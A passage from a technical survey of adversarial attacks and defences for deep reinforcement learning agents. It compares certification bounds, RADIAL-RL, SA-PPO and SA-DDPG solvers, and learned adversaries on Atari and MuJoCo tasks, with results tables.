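To certify a DQN agent's preferred action $a^*$, one computes an upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)$ for every other action $a$. If all these bounds are below zero, $a^*$ has the highest Q-value for every observation in the box. Bounding the difference is better than bounding each $Q$ separately. Suppose $Q(\hat s,\text{left})=10+x$ and $Q(\hat s,\text{stay})=9+x$, where the perturbation can move $x$ anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The separate ranges, 9 to 11 and 8 to 10, overlap, so they don't establish which action has the higher value. But $Q(\hat s,\text{stay})-Q(\hat s,\text{left})$ is always $-1$, so the agent goes left whatever the perturbation.

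If every decision in an episode has a certificate, the attacker cannot change any action, so the return is also certified. Zhang and colleagues certified the rewards of their Pong episodes this way. The guarantee covers only the starting conditions they tested, since a new start could lead to a decision without a certificate.

A single uncertified decision invalidates the argument, because a different action may lead to states that the original episode never reached. One would then have to follow every possible action. At BankHeist's certification rate of 0.984, an episode of 1,000 decisions has 16 uncertified ones. With two possible actions at each, there are $2^{16}=65{,}536$ sequences to check, even if the new paths contain no further uncertified decisions. At RoadRunner's rate of 0.475, there are about $10^{158}$.

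For continuous actions, the certificate is an upper bound on how far the action can move. Each action coordinate runs from $-1$ to 1. On Hopper, the average bound was 0.05 for SA-DDPG with convex relaxation and 2.61 for ordinary DDPG. On Ant, the bounds were 0.18 and 3.97. The defended agents had smaller bounds even though Zhang and colleagues used plain IBP for them and the much tighter CROWN for the ordinary agents, which is evidence that training had made the defended networks easy to bound.

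Guaranteeing reward from such a limit would also require bounds on the simulator. The 2020 theorem on lost value needs no such bounds, but it is far too loose. For SA-PPO on Hopper, the average certified KL divergence is 0.123, which allows a total variation distance of about 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is roughly 50 times the distance at which the theorem stops being informative.

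#### Following the possible actions

Oikarinen and colleagues define an "absolute worst-case reward" by following every action that the bounds allow at every step and taking the lowest total reward. For a deterministic agent and game, this is a true lower bound, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Their faster alternative, the greedy worst-case reward (GWC), follows only the allowed action with the lowest $Q$ at each step.

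GWC is an estimate, not a certificate. It can be too high, because the action with the lowest $Q$ now may not lead to the worst total. It can also be too low, because loose bounds may include actions that no real perturbation can cause. On a small task, whether the Freeway agent scores its first point within 80 frames, GWC and the absolute version agreed at three of the five budgets tested. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the remaining three.

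On RoadRunner, the convex SA-DQN agent had a certification rate of 0.602 in the re-test, compared with the original 0.475. It scored 44,300 under PGD, but its GWC was zero, so either PGD missed a devastating attack or the bounds included actions that no attacker can produce.

#### Adding noise to bound the return

Another approach adds Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to each observation before the agent acts. An attacker who shifts the observation by $\delta$ then only shifts the centre of the noise. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy observations have similar distributions with and without the attack, which limits how much the distribution of returns can change. The return certificates in *CROP* use this idea, as do *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

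Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such certificates to users who dislike variable returns. They replace the expected return with

$$U=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb E[G]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}[G],$$

where a negative $\beta$ means aversion to risk. If the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average is 0.5, but with $\beta=-0.6$ its value $U$ is about 0.43.

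The lower bound on $U$ takes four steps to compute:

1. Run the noisy agent without an attack and record its returns.
2. Convert the attacker's budget into a limit on the distance between the distributions of episodes with and without the attack. For a budget $\varepsilon$ on the sum of absolute changes, the total variation distance is at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
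3. Find the worst value of $U$ among all distributions within that distance. This is a convex problem, and an equivalent form of it has only two unknowns.
4. Allow for sampling error, so that the bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

The experiments used Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. On Lunar Lander, training with moderate risk aversion raised the certified bounds, especially at larger budgets. The bounds rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$, then fell at $-0.8$. A possible explanation comes from the maintenance problem, where a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading of a badly worn machine still leads to a repair. An agent that is too cautious, however, wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

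These certificates do not cover the standard attacker. Li and colleagues assume that only the first observation is perturbed, and their budget limits the total size of the perturbations over an episode. A standard attacker on Hopper can shift all 11 coordinates by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps, for a total Euclidean length of about 7.9. The largest budgets Li and colleagues tested were just under 1. The guarantees may be weak even within that range. With Lunar Lander's noise width of 0.05, a budget of 0.2 gives a distance limit of 0.95 in step 2, which allows almost any change in the returns.

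### Other agents built on output bounds

Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used bounds without retraining the agent. Their method draws a box around the observation the agent receives, using the attacker's budget to make the box large enough to contain the true state. The agent computes a lower bound on each action's $Q$ over the box and takes the action with the highest lower bound. If "left" has an estimated $Q$ of 10 that could be as low as 4, and "stay" has an estimate of 9 that can't fall below 7, the agent stays. The guarantee applies to the network's estimates of $Q$, which may be wrong.

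*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Mirman and colleagues, 2019) trains two networks. One learns $Q$ in the normal way, and a student network learns to imitate its choices under a certified defence from image classification. The robustness constraint therefore interferes less with learning $Q$. The students are the imitation-learning agents in the Atari table. They performed well under attack on Pong and Freeway but scored only 239 on BankHeist without an attack, against 1,235 for convex SA-DQN. The comparison is rough because the imitation agents faced a weaker attack and the two groups trained their agents separately.

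#### RADIAL-RL: weighting changes by their cost

The SA regulariser penalises a change of action whether or not the new action is worse. RADIAL-RL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, uses $Q$ to decide which changes matter. Its training loss is $\kappa L_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary loss. For DQN, the adversarial part is the average of

$$\sum_y D_y\,\max\!\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12D_y\big),\qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

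Here $a$ is the action taken, $y$ runs over the other actions, and the bars mark upper and lower bounds over the box. The second factor measures how far the ranges of the two actions overlap, plus a safety margin. The first factor, $D_y$, makes the penalty for overlap large only when $y$ is much worse than $a$.

Suppose the $Q$ values of "left", "stay" and "right" are 10, 9 and 2, and a perturbation can move each by up to 3. "Left" can fall to 7, while "stay" can rise to 12 and "right" to 5. The loss for "stay" is $1\times(12-7+0.5)=5.5$, and for "right" it is $8\times(5-7+4)=16$, so most of the loss comes from by far the worst action. With the same bounds, the SA hinge is $12-7=5$ and comes entirely from "stay", a nearly harmless mistake.

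RADIAL-RL needs only plain interval bounds, and its DQN agents took 17 hours to train, including ordinary training, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware. Its scores below are averages over 20 runs and are compared with those of the SA-DQN agents trained with convex relaxation. Both sets of agents were trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Certified actions |
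|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 1.000 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.894 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 1.000 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 0.998 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 0.976 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 0.981 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0.602 |
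| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 0.994 |

The two defences perform similarly at the training budget, except on Freeway and BankHeist, where RADIAL-DQN keeps more ordinary reward. Its advantage is clearest at larger budgets. On Pong, only the agent with the lower certification rate at 1/255 survived at 5/255.

Part of the Freeway difference may come from the margin. Oikarinen and colleagues report that SA-DQN requires a fixed gap of 1 between the top action's value and the rest, even when the true values differ by less. In those cases the network can meet the requirement only by distorting its $Q$ estimates, and they found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated $Q$ in a Freeway episode. RADIAL-DQN's margin shrinks with the true difference, but its performance is still sensitive to the margin's coefficient. Raising the coefficient from one half to three quarters cut the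 ordinary RoadRunner score from 44,495 to 4,870.

For PPO, RADIAL-RL puts the worst case into the ordinary objective. Training uses the lowest probability that a perturbation could give an action if the action turned out better than the agent's average in that state, and the highest if it turned out worse. Suppose the action 0 turned out well in the small network from the start of this section. With a variance of 0.04, a perturbation can reduce its probability density to 61 per cent of the peak, but interval bounds allow it to fall to 14 per cent.

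Oikarinen and colleagues also trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On the full range of levels in Fruitbot, PGD at 5/255 cut ordinary PPO's score from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL-PPO's fell from 26.1 to 25.8. The defence also lowered unattacked scores on the training levels, from 8.7 to 6.6 in Jumper.

The experiments on robot tasks used the MAD attack, and the comparison was SA-PPO, which is trained by convex relaxation. The training budget was 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 0.075 for the other tasks.

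| Task | Agent | No attack | MAD, 0.0375 | MAD, 0.075 | MAD, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,635 | 1,969 | 1,283 | 670 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,924 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 5,108 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper | PPO | 2,741 | 2,034 | 1,524 | 970 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,365 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,685 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
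| | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

RADIAL-PPO has the highest scores on Walker2d and Hopper, though it already had much of its lead on Walker2d before the attack. On HalfCheetah, undefended PPO beat both defences at budgets up to 0.075, but SA-PPO scored highest at the full budget, with no drop from its score before the attack.

MAD is a weak basis for ranking these agents. RS did far more damage to the undefended Walker2d agent in 2020, but Oikarinen and colleagues report no results under RS. They also tried an attack that uses a learned model of the robot to push it off course over three steps, but it did only about as much damage as MAD.

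## Defence by Langevin dynamics, and how the two solvers compared

Convex relaxation covers every observation in the box, but its bounds can be loose, and it needs a bounding rule for every layer of the network. The alternative is to search the box for a bad observation and train the agent against whatever the search finds. Zhang and colleagues search with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient ascent with random noise added to each step.

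### The noisy search

Let $\mathcal R_s(\hat s)$ be the KL divergence between the agent's action distributions on the true observation $s$ and the false one $\hat s$. The search starts at $\hat s^0=s$ and repeats this update $K$ times:

$$\hat s^{k+1}=\operatorname{proj}_{B(s)}\!\left(\hat s^{k}+\eta_k\nabla\mathcal R_s(\hat s^{k})+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta_k}{\beta_k}}\;\xi\right).$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size and $\xi$ is noise drawn afresh from a standard normal distribution for each coordinate. A larger inverse temperature $\beta_k$ gives less noise. The projection keeps the observation in the box, as in PGD. The update in the 2020 paper has a minus sign in front of the gradient, which must be a mistake, because the search has to maximise the penalty. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, give the same update with a plus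 sign.

For a PPO agent, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal R_s(\hat s)=J(\hat s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of the average action $\mu$ with respect to each input. At $\hat s=s$ the last factor is zero, so the gradient is exactly zero however steep the network is.

The small network from the previous section, $\mu=|2s-1|$, shows the effect. The true state is 0.5, the budget is 0.1 and the action's variance is 0.04. A shift of $\delta$ changes the action by $2|\delta|$, so

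$$\mathcal R=\frac{(2\delta)^2}{2\times0.04}=50\delta^2,\qquad \frac{d\mathcal R}{d\delta}=100\,\delta.$$

With a step size of 0.01, each step without noise doubles the shift, from $\delta$ to $\delta+0.01\times100\delta=2\delta$. Plain gradient ascent starts at zero and stays there, so it finds a penalty of 0 when the true maximum is 0.5. Suppose instead that noise in the first step shifts the observation by 0.001. Ignoring later noise, repeated doubling brings the shift to 0.064 after seven steps. The eighth step would take it to 0.128, but the projection cuts this back to 0.1, the edge of the box, where the penalty is 0.5. If the noise pushes the other way, the search reaches the opposite edge and finds the same penalty.

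DDPG's problem is slightly different, because its penalty is the distance between two actions, which has a sharp point, and so no defined gradient, at the true observation. A random first step avoids that point too. DQN needs no noise, because the SA hinge compares the estimates of two different actions, and the gap between them normally has a nonzero gradient at the true observation. The Atari experiments therefore used PGD, so convex relaxation's advantage in those games doesn't show how it compares with SGLD.

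In training, Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of size $\varepsilon/10$ for PPO and five of size $\varepsilon/5$ for DDPG, with $\beta=10^{-5}$. This value can't be the inverse temperature in the formula. On Hopper, it would give noise with a standard deviation of about 39 at every step, in a box that extends 0.075 in each direction, so the search would jump between random corners of the box. If $10^{-5}$ is the temperature, $1/\beta$, the standard deviation is about 0.0004, a twentieth of the step size. That much noise would move the search off its starting point but could free it from only the shallowest local maxima.

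### What happens when the search stops early

Like any gradient search, SGLD gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be far below the true maximum, and that reducing the bound does not guarantee reducing the maximum.

Suppose the agent's average action is $\mathrm{ReLU}(20s-11.6)$, and the true state, budget and variance are the same as before. The action is 0 for every observation up to 0.58, then rises steeply to 0.4 at 0.6. The search starts at 0.5 and encounters only zero gradients, because its ten tiny random moves don't bring it near 0.58. It therefore returns a penalty of 0, while the true penalty is $0.4^2/0.08=2$. An attacker can find the weakness by trying both ends of the box. Interval bounds also give exactly 2 for this network.

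Training on such a search corrects only the faults that the search finds. A network with steep changes where the search doesn't reach has the same low loss as a network with no steep changes. The risk is greatest when the box is large and the search takes few steps.

SGLD works on any network with usable gradients and needs no bounding rule for each layer, but it does not certify robustness. With PPO, it was also faster than convex relaxation. Training an agent for Hopper took 0.57 hours with ordinary PPO, 1.17 with SA-PPO using SGLD, and 1.38 with SA-PPO using convex relaxation. The difference was larger on Humanoid, where the three methods took 4.6, 11 and 20 hours respectively. For DDPG on Ant, SGLD was slower, taking 8.2 hours compared with 7.7 for convex relaxation.

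### A fault in the code and a better search

Andam and colleagues report that the original SA-PPO code scaled the noise incorrectly and that most later codebases inherited the mistake from it. The error matters most early in training, when the budget and the steps are still small, because the search is then almost plain gradient ascent from a point where the gradient is zero. In the example with $\mu=|2s-1|$, the first push is 0.00001 instead of 0.001. After ten steps the search has reached a shift of 0.005, and the reported penalty is 0.0013 instead of 0.5. If the 2020 agents were trained with the released code, they faced a weaker search than the published formula describes.

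To compare the two solvers, Andam and colleagues also trained an agent with convex relaxation while recording the penalties that other methods found for the same network. They describe the gap between convex relaxation and ten-step SGLD as "huge". Convex relaxation's upper bound could be far too high, or SGLD's lower bound far too low. But a third method, power iteration, found larger penalties than SGLD with a single step. Power iteration also evaluates real observations, so its result is another lower bound, and the larger of two lower bounds is closer to the true value. At least part of the gap therefore arose because SGLD missed bad observations.

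To avoid the zero gradient, power iteration picks a random direction, moves a tiny distance along it (a thousandth, for example) and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the true observation and moves every coordinate by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of that gradient. The single-step version is essentially FGSM with the gradient computed slightly away from the true observation. In the example, it moves to 0.4 or 0.6 and finds the exact maximum.

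The method comes from virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed for image classification several years before SA-PPO. A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper objected that virtual adversarial training uses exactly the same regulariser. For PPO the resemblance is close, since both methods penalise the largest KL divergence that a small input change can cause. The paper's own contributions are the argument from lost reward and the versions for DDPG and DQN. On this later evidence, its SGLD solver was worse than the one virtual adversarial training already had.

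### SA-PPO under five attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained agents for two million steps on Hopper and Walker2d and ten million on Humanoid. They used training settings tuned for ordinary PPO and adjusted only the penalty weight $\kappa$ for SA-PPO. They ran five attacks at the standard budgets: random noise, the $V$-based critic attack, MAD, RS, and the hybrid of RS and MAD. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over 50 episodes, without an attack and under the attack that lowered the average most.

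| Task | Agent | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 ± 542 | 734 ± 45 |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 ± 329 | 1,403 ± 55 |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 3,704 ± 2 | 1,224 ± 48 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 ± 38 | 914 ± 54 |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 4,912 ± 189 | 2,468 ± 1,205 |
| | SA-PPO, convex | 4,487 ± 61 | 2,076 ± 667 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 ± 1,074 | 884 ± 356 |
| | SA-PPO, SGLD | 6,624 ± 26 | 6,074 ± 1,108 |
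| | SA-PPO, convex | 6,401 ± 157 | 4,690 ± 1,245 |

Both versions of the defence raised the agent's reward under attack on every task. The better agent still lost 60 per cent of its reward on Hopper and half on Walker2d. Humanoid was the only task on which an agent kept nearly all of its reward.

SGLD has the higher attack reward on all three tasks, despite being the weaker search. Dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, gives the uncertainty of the average. On Hopper the solvers differ by 179 points with a combined uncertainty of about 10, and on Humanoid by about 1,380 with an uncertainty of about 240. Luck in the choice of episodes can't explain either difference. On Walker2d the difference is 392 with an uncertainty of 195, which is borderline.

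This calculation treats the agents as fixed, and each row describes a single trained agent. Retraining with the same method gives a different agent, sometimes much better or worse. For this reason, one reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked for the spread across training runs, and the published version includes box plots of at least 15 retrained agents per method, attacked in the same way. Most SA-PPO agents did better under attack than ordinary PPO agents, and the median and both quartiles were higher. This is good evidence that the penalty helps against these attacks. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that either solver works better than the other.

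The Humanoid result also depends on the strength of the attack. When the RS attack's value network was trained without its smoothness penalty, the two defended agents looked about equally robust, with rewards of 6,115 for SGLD and 6,241 for convex relaxation. With the penalty, the convex agent's reward fell to 4,707, while the SGLD agent's was 6,200. The SGLD agent may really be more robust, or the attacker may have found a useful value network for the convex agent but not for the SGLD agent.

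Loose bounds are another possible reason for the convex agent's lower score. Humanoid has 376 inputs, and the certified KL divergence for its convex agent averages 3.5, compared with 0.12 on Hopper. For normal distributions with equal variance, a KL divergence of 3.5 allows a total variation distance of about 0.81, so the certificate rules out little. If the bound greatly exaggerates how much the agent's actions change, lowering the penalty weight to protect ordinary reward allows larger actual changes.

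MAD, which maximises the same quantity that the training penalises, had little effect on the defended agents. The SGLD agent for Walker2d scored 4,756 under MAD and 2,606 under RS. The defence had made it hard to change the agent's actions by much, but a smaller change in a harmful direction could still make the robot fall.

#### Falls and ordinary reward

Average reward measures safety only indirectly, and another reviewer pointed out that none of the experiments treated a fall as the outcome to avoid. Zhang and colleagues then counted the episodes in which the robot stayed upright. On Humanoid, the ordinary PPO agent stayed upright in 2 per cent of 50 episodes without an attack and in none under attack, while SA-PPO stayed upright in 68 and 34 per cent respectively. A robot that falls in two-thirds of its attacked episodes is not safe by any ordinary standard, even if its average reward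 is far above that of the undefended agent. On Ant, SA-DDPG never fell, with or without an attack, whereas ordinary DDPG stayed upright in 56 per cent of episodes without an attack and in none under attack.

The penalty also raised the ordinary reward on Humanoid, and the gain held when the agents were retrained. Some of the gain may come from ordinary PPO's sensitivity to its settings. PPO earned only about 2,000 on this task with the settings from earlier research, and Zhang and colleagues had to change the learning rates to reach about 5,000. SA-PPO earned a high reward with either set.

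#### A second test in 2026

Andam and colleagues retrained SA-PPO in their own software library, whose default solver is convex relaxation, and tested it against 432 RS attackers, each configured differently. On Hopper, the strongest attacker reduced the reward from 3,555 to 1,363, close to the 2020 result. On HalfCheetah, the reward fell only from 4,903 to 3,796. On Walker2d, it fell from 6,129 to 803, well below the 2,076 that the convex-relaxation agent kept under attack in 2020.

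The two Walker2d agents are different, and the simulator version has changed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the original agent was equally fragile. It does show that the method can produce an agent that scores higher without an attack but much lower under one. The standard deviation of 1,691 suggests that this agent still walked well in some of the attacked episodes.

### SA-DDPG: a different winner on different tasks

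For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents with each method and reported the one with the median reward under the strongest attack. A lucky training run is less likely to skew this comparison than one based on a single agent per method. They used five tasks. In Inverted Pendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart for a maximum reward of 1,000, with a budget of 0.3. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, with a budget of 1.5. Rewards in Reacher are negative, so closer to zero is better. The other three tasks use the standard budgets.

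Each cell gives the average reward without an attack, then the average reward and its standard deviation under the strongest of the five attacks.

| Task | DDPG | SA-DDPG, SGLD | SA-DDPG, convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 / 142 ± 180 | 2,186 / 2,007 ± 686 | 2,254 / 1,820 ± 635 |
| Hopper | 3,302 / 606 ± 124 | 3,068 / 1,609 ± 676 | 3,128 / 1,202 ± 402 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 / 92 ± 1 | 1,000 / 423 ± 281 | 1,000 / 1,000 ± 0 |
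| Reacher | −4.4 / −27.9 ± 4.4 | −5.4 / −12.1 ± 4.6 | −5.2 / −12.4 ± 3.8 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 / 790 ± 985 | 3,318 / 1,210 ± 979 | 4,540 / 1,986 ± 1,993 |

The solvers are indistinguishable on Ant and Reacher, where the differences are about 1.4 and 0.4 times their uncertainty. SGLD is ahead of convex relaxation on Hopper by 407 points, nearly four times the uncertainty. Convex relaxation is ahead on Walker2d by 776 points, about two and a half times the uncertainty, and far ahead on Inverted Pendulum.

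The Walker2d difference comes from one attack, which uses the agent's own critic, as the 2017 attack on DDPG did. It reduced the SGLD agent's reward to 1,210 and the convex agent's to 2,245. Without it, their lowest rewards would have been nearly equal, at 1,933 and 1,986. Because the attack's strength depends on the quality of the critic, this is weak evidence that one actor is more robust than the other. The critic attack was also the most damaging to the SGLD agent on Inverted Pendulum, but there the other attacks support the same ranking. MAD reduced that agent's reward to 733 and the hybrid attack reduced it to 724, while the convex agent scored 1,000 under all five attacks.

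The convex pendulum agent got a perfect score even though the certified limit on the change in its action, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.79, not much below the 0.99 for ordinary DDPG. Either the bound was loose or the agent could correct large errors before the pole fell.

Together, the PPO and DDPG results give no reason to prefer either solver for robot control on attack reward alone. Anyone who needs a certificate has to use convex relaxation. Otherwise, the 2026 comparison makes power iteration a better first choice than SGLD, although Andam and colleagues compared only the penalties the two methods found, not agents trained with each.

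### Were the adversarial-training baselines fair?

Zhang and colleagues also compared their defence with agents trained under attack, for either half or all of their training steps. For PPO the results were disastrous even without an attack:

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Attacked in 50% of steps | Attacked in 100% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
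| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

These agents never learned the task, so their low rewards under attack (42 and 4 on Hopper, for example) don't show how well a competent agent would withstand attacks.

The DDPG agents attacked in half their training steps earned rewards of 1,522 on Ant, 2,694 on Hopper and 1,818 on Walker2d without an attack, all fairly close to ordinary DDPG. (The paper's main table repeats the ordinary agent's figures in this row by mistake, and the appendix has the correct ones.) But the training gave them little or no protection. The strongest attack reduced their rewards to 31 on Ant and 41 on Hopper, below the 142 and 606 of agents with no defence. On Walker2d it left them at 837, about the same as an undefended agent. When every training step was attacked, the reward without an attack fell as well, to 973 on Hopper and 462 on Walker2d.

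The comparison is reasonable for DDPG, because the baseline follows the method that Pattanaik and colleagues proposed for that algorithm. It is much weaker for PPO, because the baseline agents trained against the $V$-based attack. That attack barely affected finished PPO agents on Walker2d and Humanoid, so training against it was unlikely to prepare an agent for RS.

The tuning also favoured SA-PPO. Its penalty weight was chosen from six values, and its budget rose gradually over the first three-quarters of training. The paper describes no gradual increase for the baselines. When Andam and colleagues trained PPO agents against an adversary that also learns, they found such a schedule important for convergence. Their agents scored 3,261 on Hopper and 6,132 on Walker2d without an attack, so training PPO under attack does not necessarily ruin ordinary performance. The 2020 baselines are evidence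 against one way of training under attack, and it remains unknown whether the SA regulariser would have beaten a well-tuned alternative.

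## 2021 and 2022: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the attacks described so far optimise each perturbation for the current step only, which can miss a more damaging sequence. For example, an agent may stop at once and earn 5, or go on to a second state, where turning left earns 10 and turning right earns nothing. It normally goes on and turns left, and the attacker can reverse either decision. By the agent's ordinary $Q$, going on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 5, so an attacker that minimises $Q$ makes the agent stop, and it still earns 5. MAD does the same, because stopping is the only way to change the agent's action in the first state. An attacker that plans ahead lets the agent go on and then makes it turn right, so it earns nothing. Sun and colleagues prove that each of the four usual one-step objectives can miss the worst attack.

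An attacker can learn to plan from experience, as the agent did. For a fixed agent, as Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2020, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false observations $\hat s$. Its transition probabilities and rewards combine the environment with the agent:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat r(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,r(s,a).$$

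Any algorithm that can train an agent can therefore train the attacker. In the example, the attacker would first learn that it can make the second state worthless to the agent, and then learn to let the agent go there.

### The first trained attacks, on small tasks

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described the attacker's problem this way. If the attacker knows the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics, it can solve the MDP directly, at least for small tasks. Otherwise it can learn by trial and error from the states and rewards alone. They trained most of their attackers with DDPG, because the attacker's action is a list of real numbers. A final layer shortened any perturbation whose Euclidean length exceeded the budget.

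They also showed how the trained attacker's objective differs from that of the 2017 attacks. For an agent that outputs one exact action, the attacker's own action value is

$$Q^{\nu}(s,\hat s)=-Q^{\pi\circ\nu}(s,\pi(\hat s)).$$

The right side contains the agent's $Q$ under continued attack, not its ordinary $Q$. In the example, going on has an ordinary $Q$ of 10 but a $Q$ of 0 under continued attack.

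The table gives the average percentage of discounted reward that each attack removed at a budget of 0.05. The gradient attack is from Pattanaik and colleagues. DRQN is a version of DQN with a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier observations.

| Task | Agent | Gradient attack | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | DQN | 14.5 | 49.9 |
| | DRQN | 8.2 | 16.8 |
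| CartPole | DQN | 6.3 | 16.5 |
| | DRQN | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Lunar Lander | DDPG | none | 17.9 |

The trained attack did more harm in every case. The comparison may overstate its advantage against the DDPG agents, because Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient for those agents was faulty. The agents with memory lost less than the DQN agents, although nobody had trained them under attack. Russo and Proutiere expected this result, because an agent facing a fixed attacker has only partial information about the true state, and past observations help it infer that state.

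An attacker trained on one agent often worked on others. When Russo and Proutiere included agents that the attacker had not trained on, the average loss barely changed on CartPole and continuous MountainCar, but fell from 17.9 to 11.8 per cent on Lunar Lander.

Pong images were too large for this method, so each image was reduced to four numbers: two coordinates for the ball and one for each paddle. The attacker could change one of the four by a single pixel. After 500 training episodes, it had cut the score of an agent that normally won with the maximum to near the lowest possible. Moving a paddle by one pixel changes a few pixels by a large amount, which the standard budget of 1/255 does not allow, so the result is weak evidence about agents tested with that budget.

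Russo and Proutiere also proved a bound on lost value a year before the 2020 theorem:

$$\max_s\big|V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)\big|\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(R_{\max}+\gamma\max_s|V_\pi(s)|\Big)\max_{s,\hat s}D_{TV}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a maximum value of 100, the constant multiplying the distance is 20,000, the same as in the corrected version of the 2020 theorem. If the agent's value never exceeds 20, the constant falls to 4,160. This helps little in practice, because such an agent can lose at most 20, so the bound still stops being informative at a distance of about 0.005.

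### A learned adversary for walking robots

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applied the idea to the MuJoCo robots, with PPO as the attacker's training algorithm. Training repeats these steps:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attacker adds the perturbation to the state and clips every coordinate to the box.
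3. The agent acts on the result, and the environment moves on from the true state.
4. The attacker records the state, its perturbation and the negative of the agent's reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network.

The attacker doesn't need the agent's weights or any gradients through its network, but it does need to see the true state, replace the agent's observations, know the reward and run the agent for a very long time. When Sun and colleagues repeated the attack on the smaller robots, they trained each attacker for 2 million steps, or at least 2,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The result also depends on PPO's settings, so the 2021 paper reports the strongest of 100 to 200 adversaries trained against each agent with different learning rates and amounts of exploration. The paper calls the attack "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only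 approximates the worst adversary.

The table compares this learned adversary with RS, the strongest earlier attack. The SA-PPO agents were trained with convex relaxation. The budget is 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah and the usual one for the other tasks. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

| Task | Agent | No attack | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
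| | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Under RS, the undefended Ant and HalfCheetah agents more or less stopped moving, which earns a small positive reward. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which is why their rewards were negative. Another black-box attack, called snooping, trains an imitation of the agent on 100 recorded episodes and computes MAD perturbations on the imitation. It left the undefended Ant agent with a reward of 3,668, so the learned adversary's advantage there does not come from better access to the network.

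The defended agents also lost more under the learned adversary than under RS, except on Hopper, where the difference of 54 points is smaller than the uncertainty of the average, about 110. SA-PPO kept 83 per cent of its ordinary reward on HalfCheetah, 65 per cent on Walker2d, 59 per cent on Ant and 29 per cent on Hopper.

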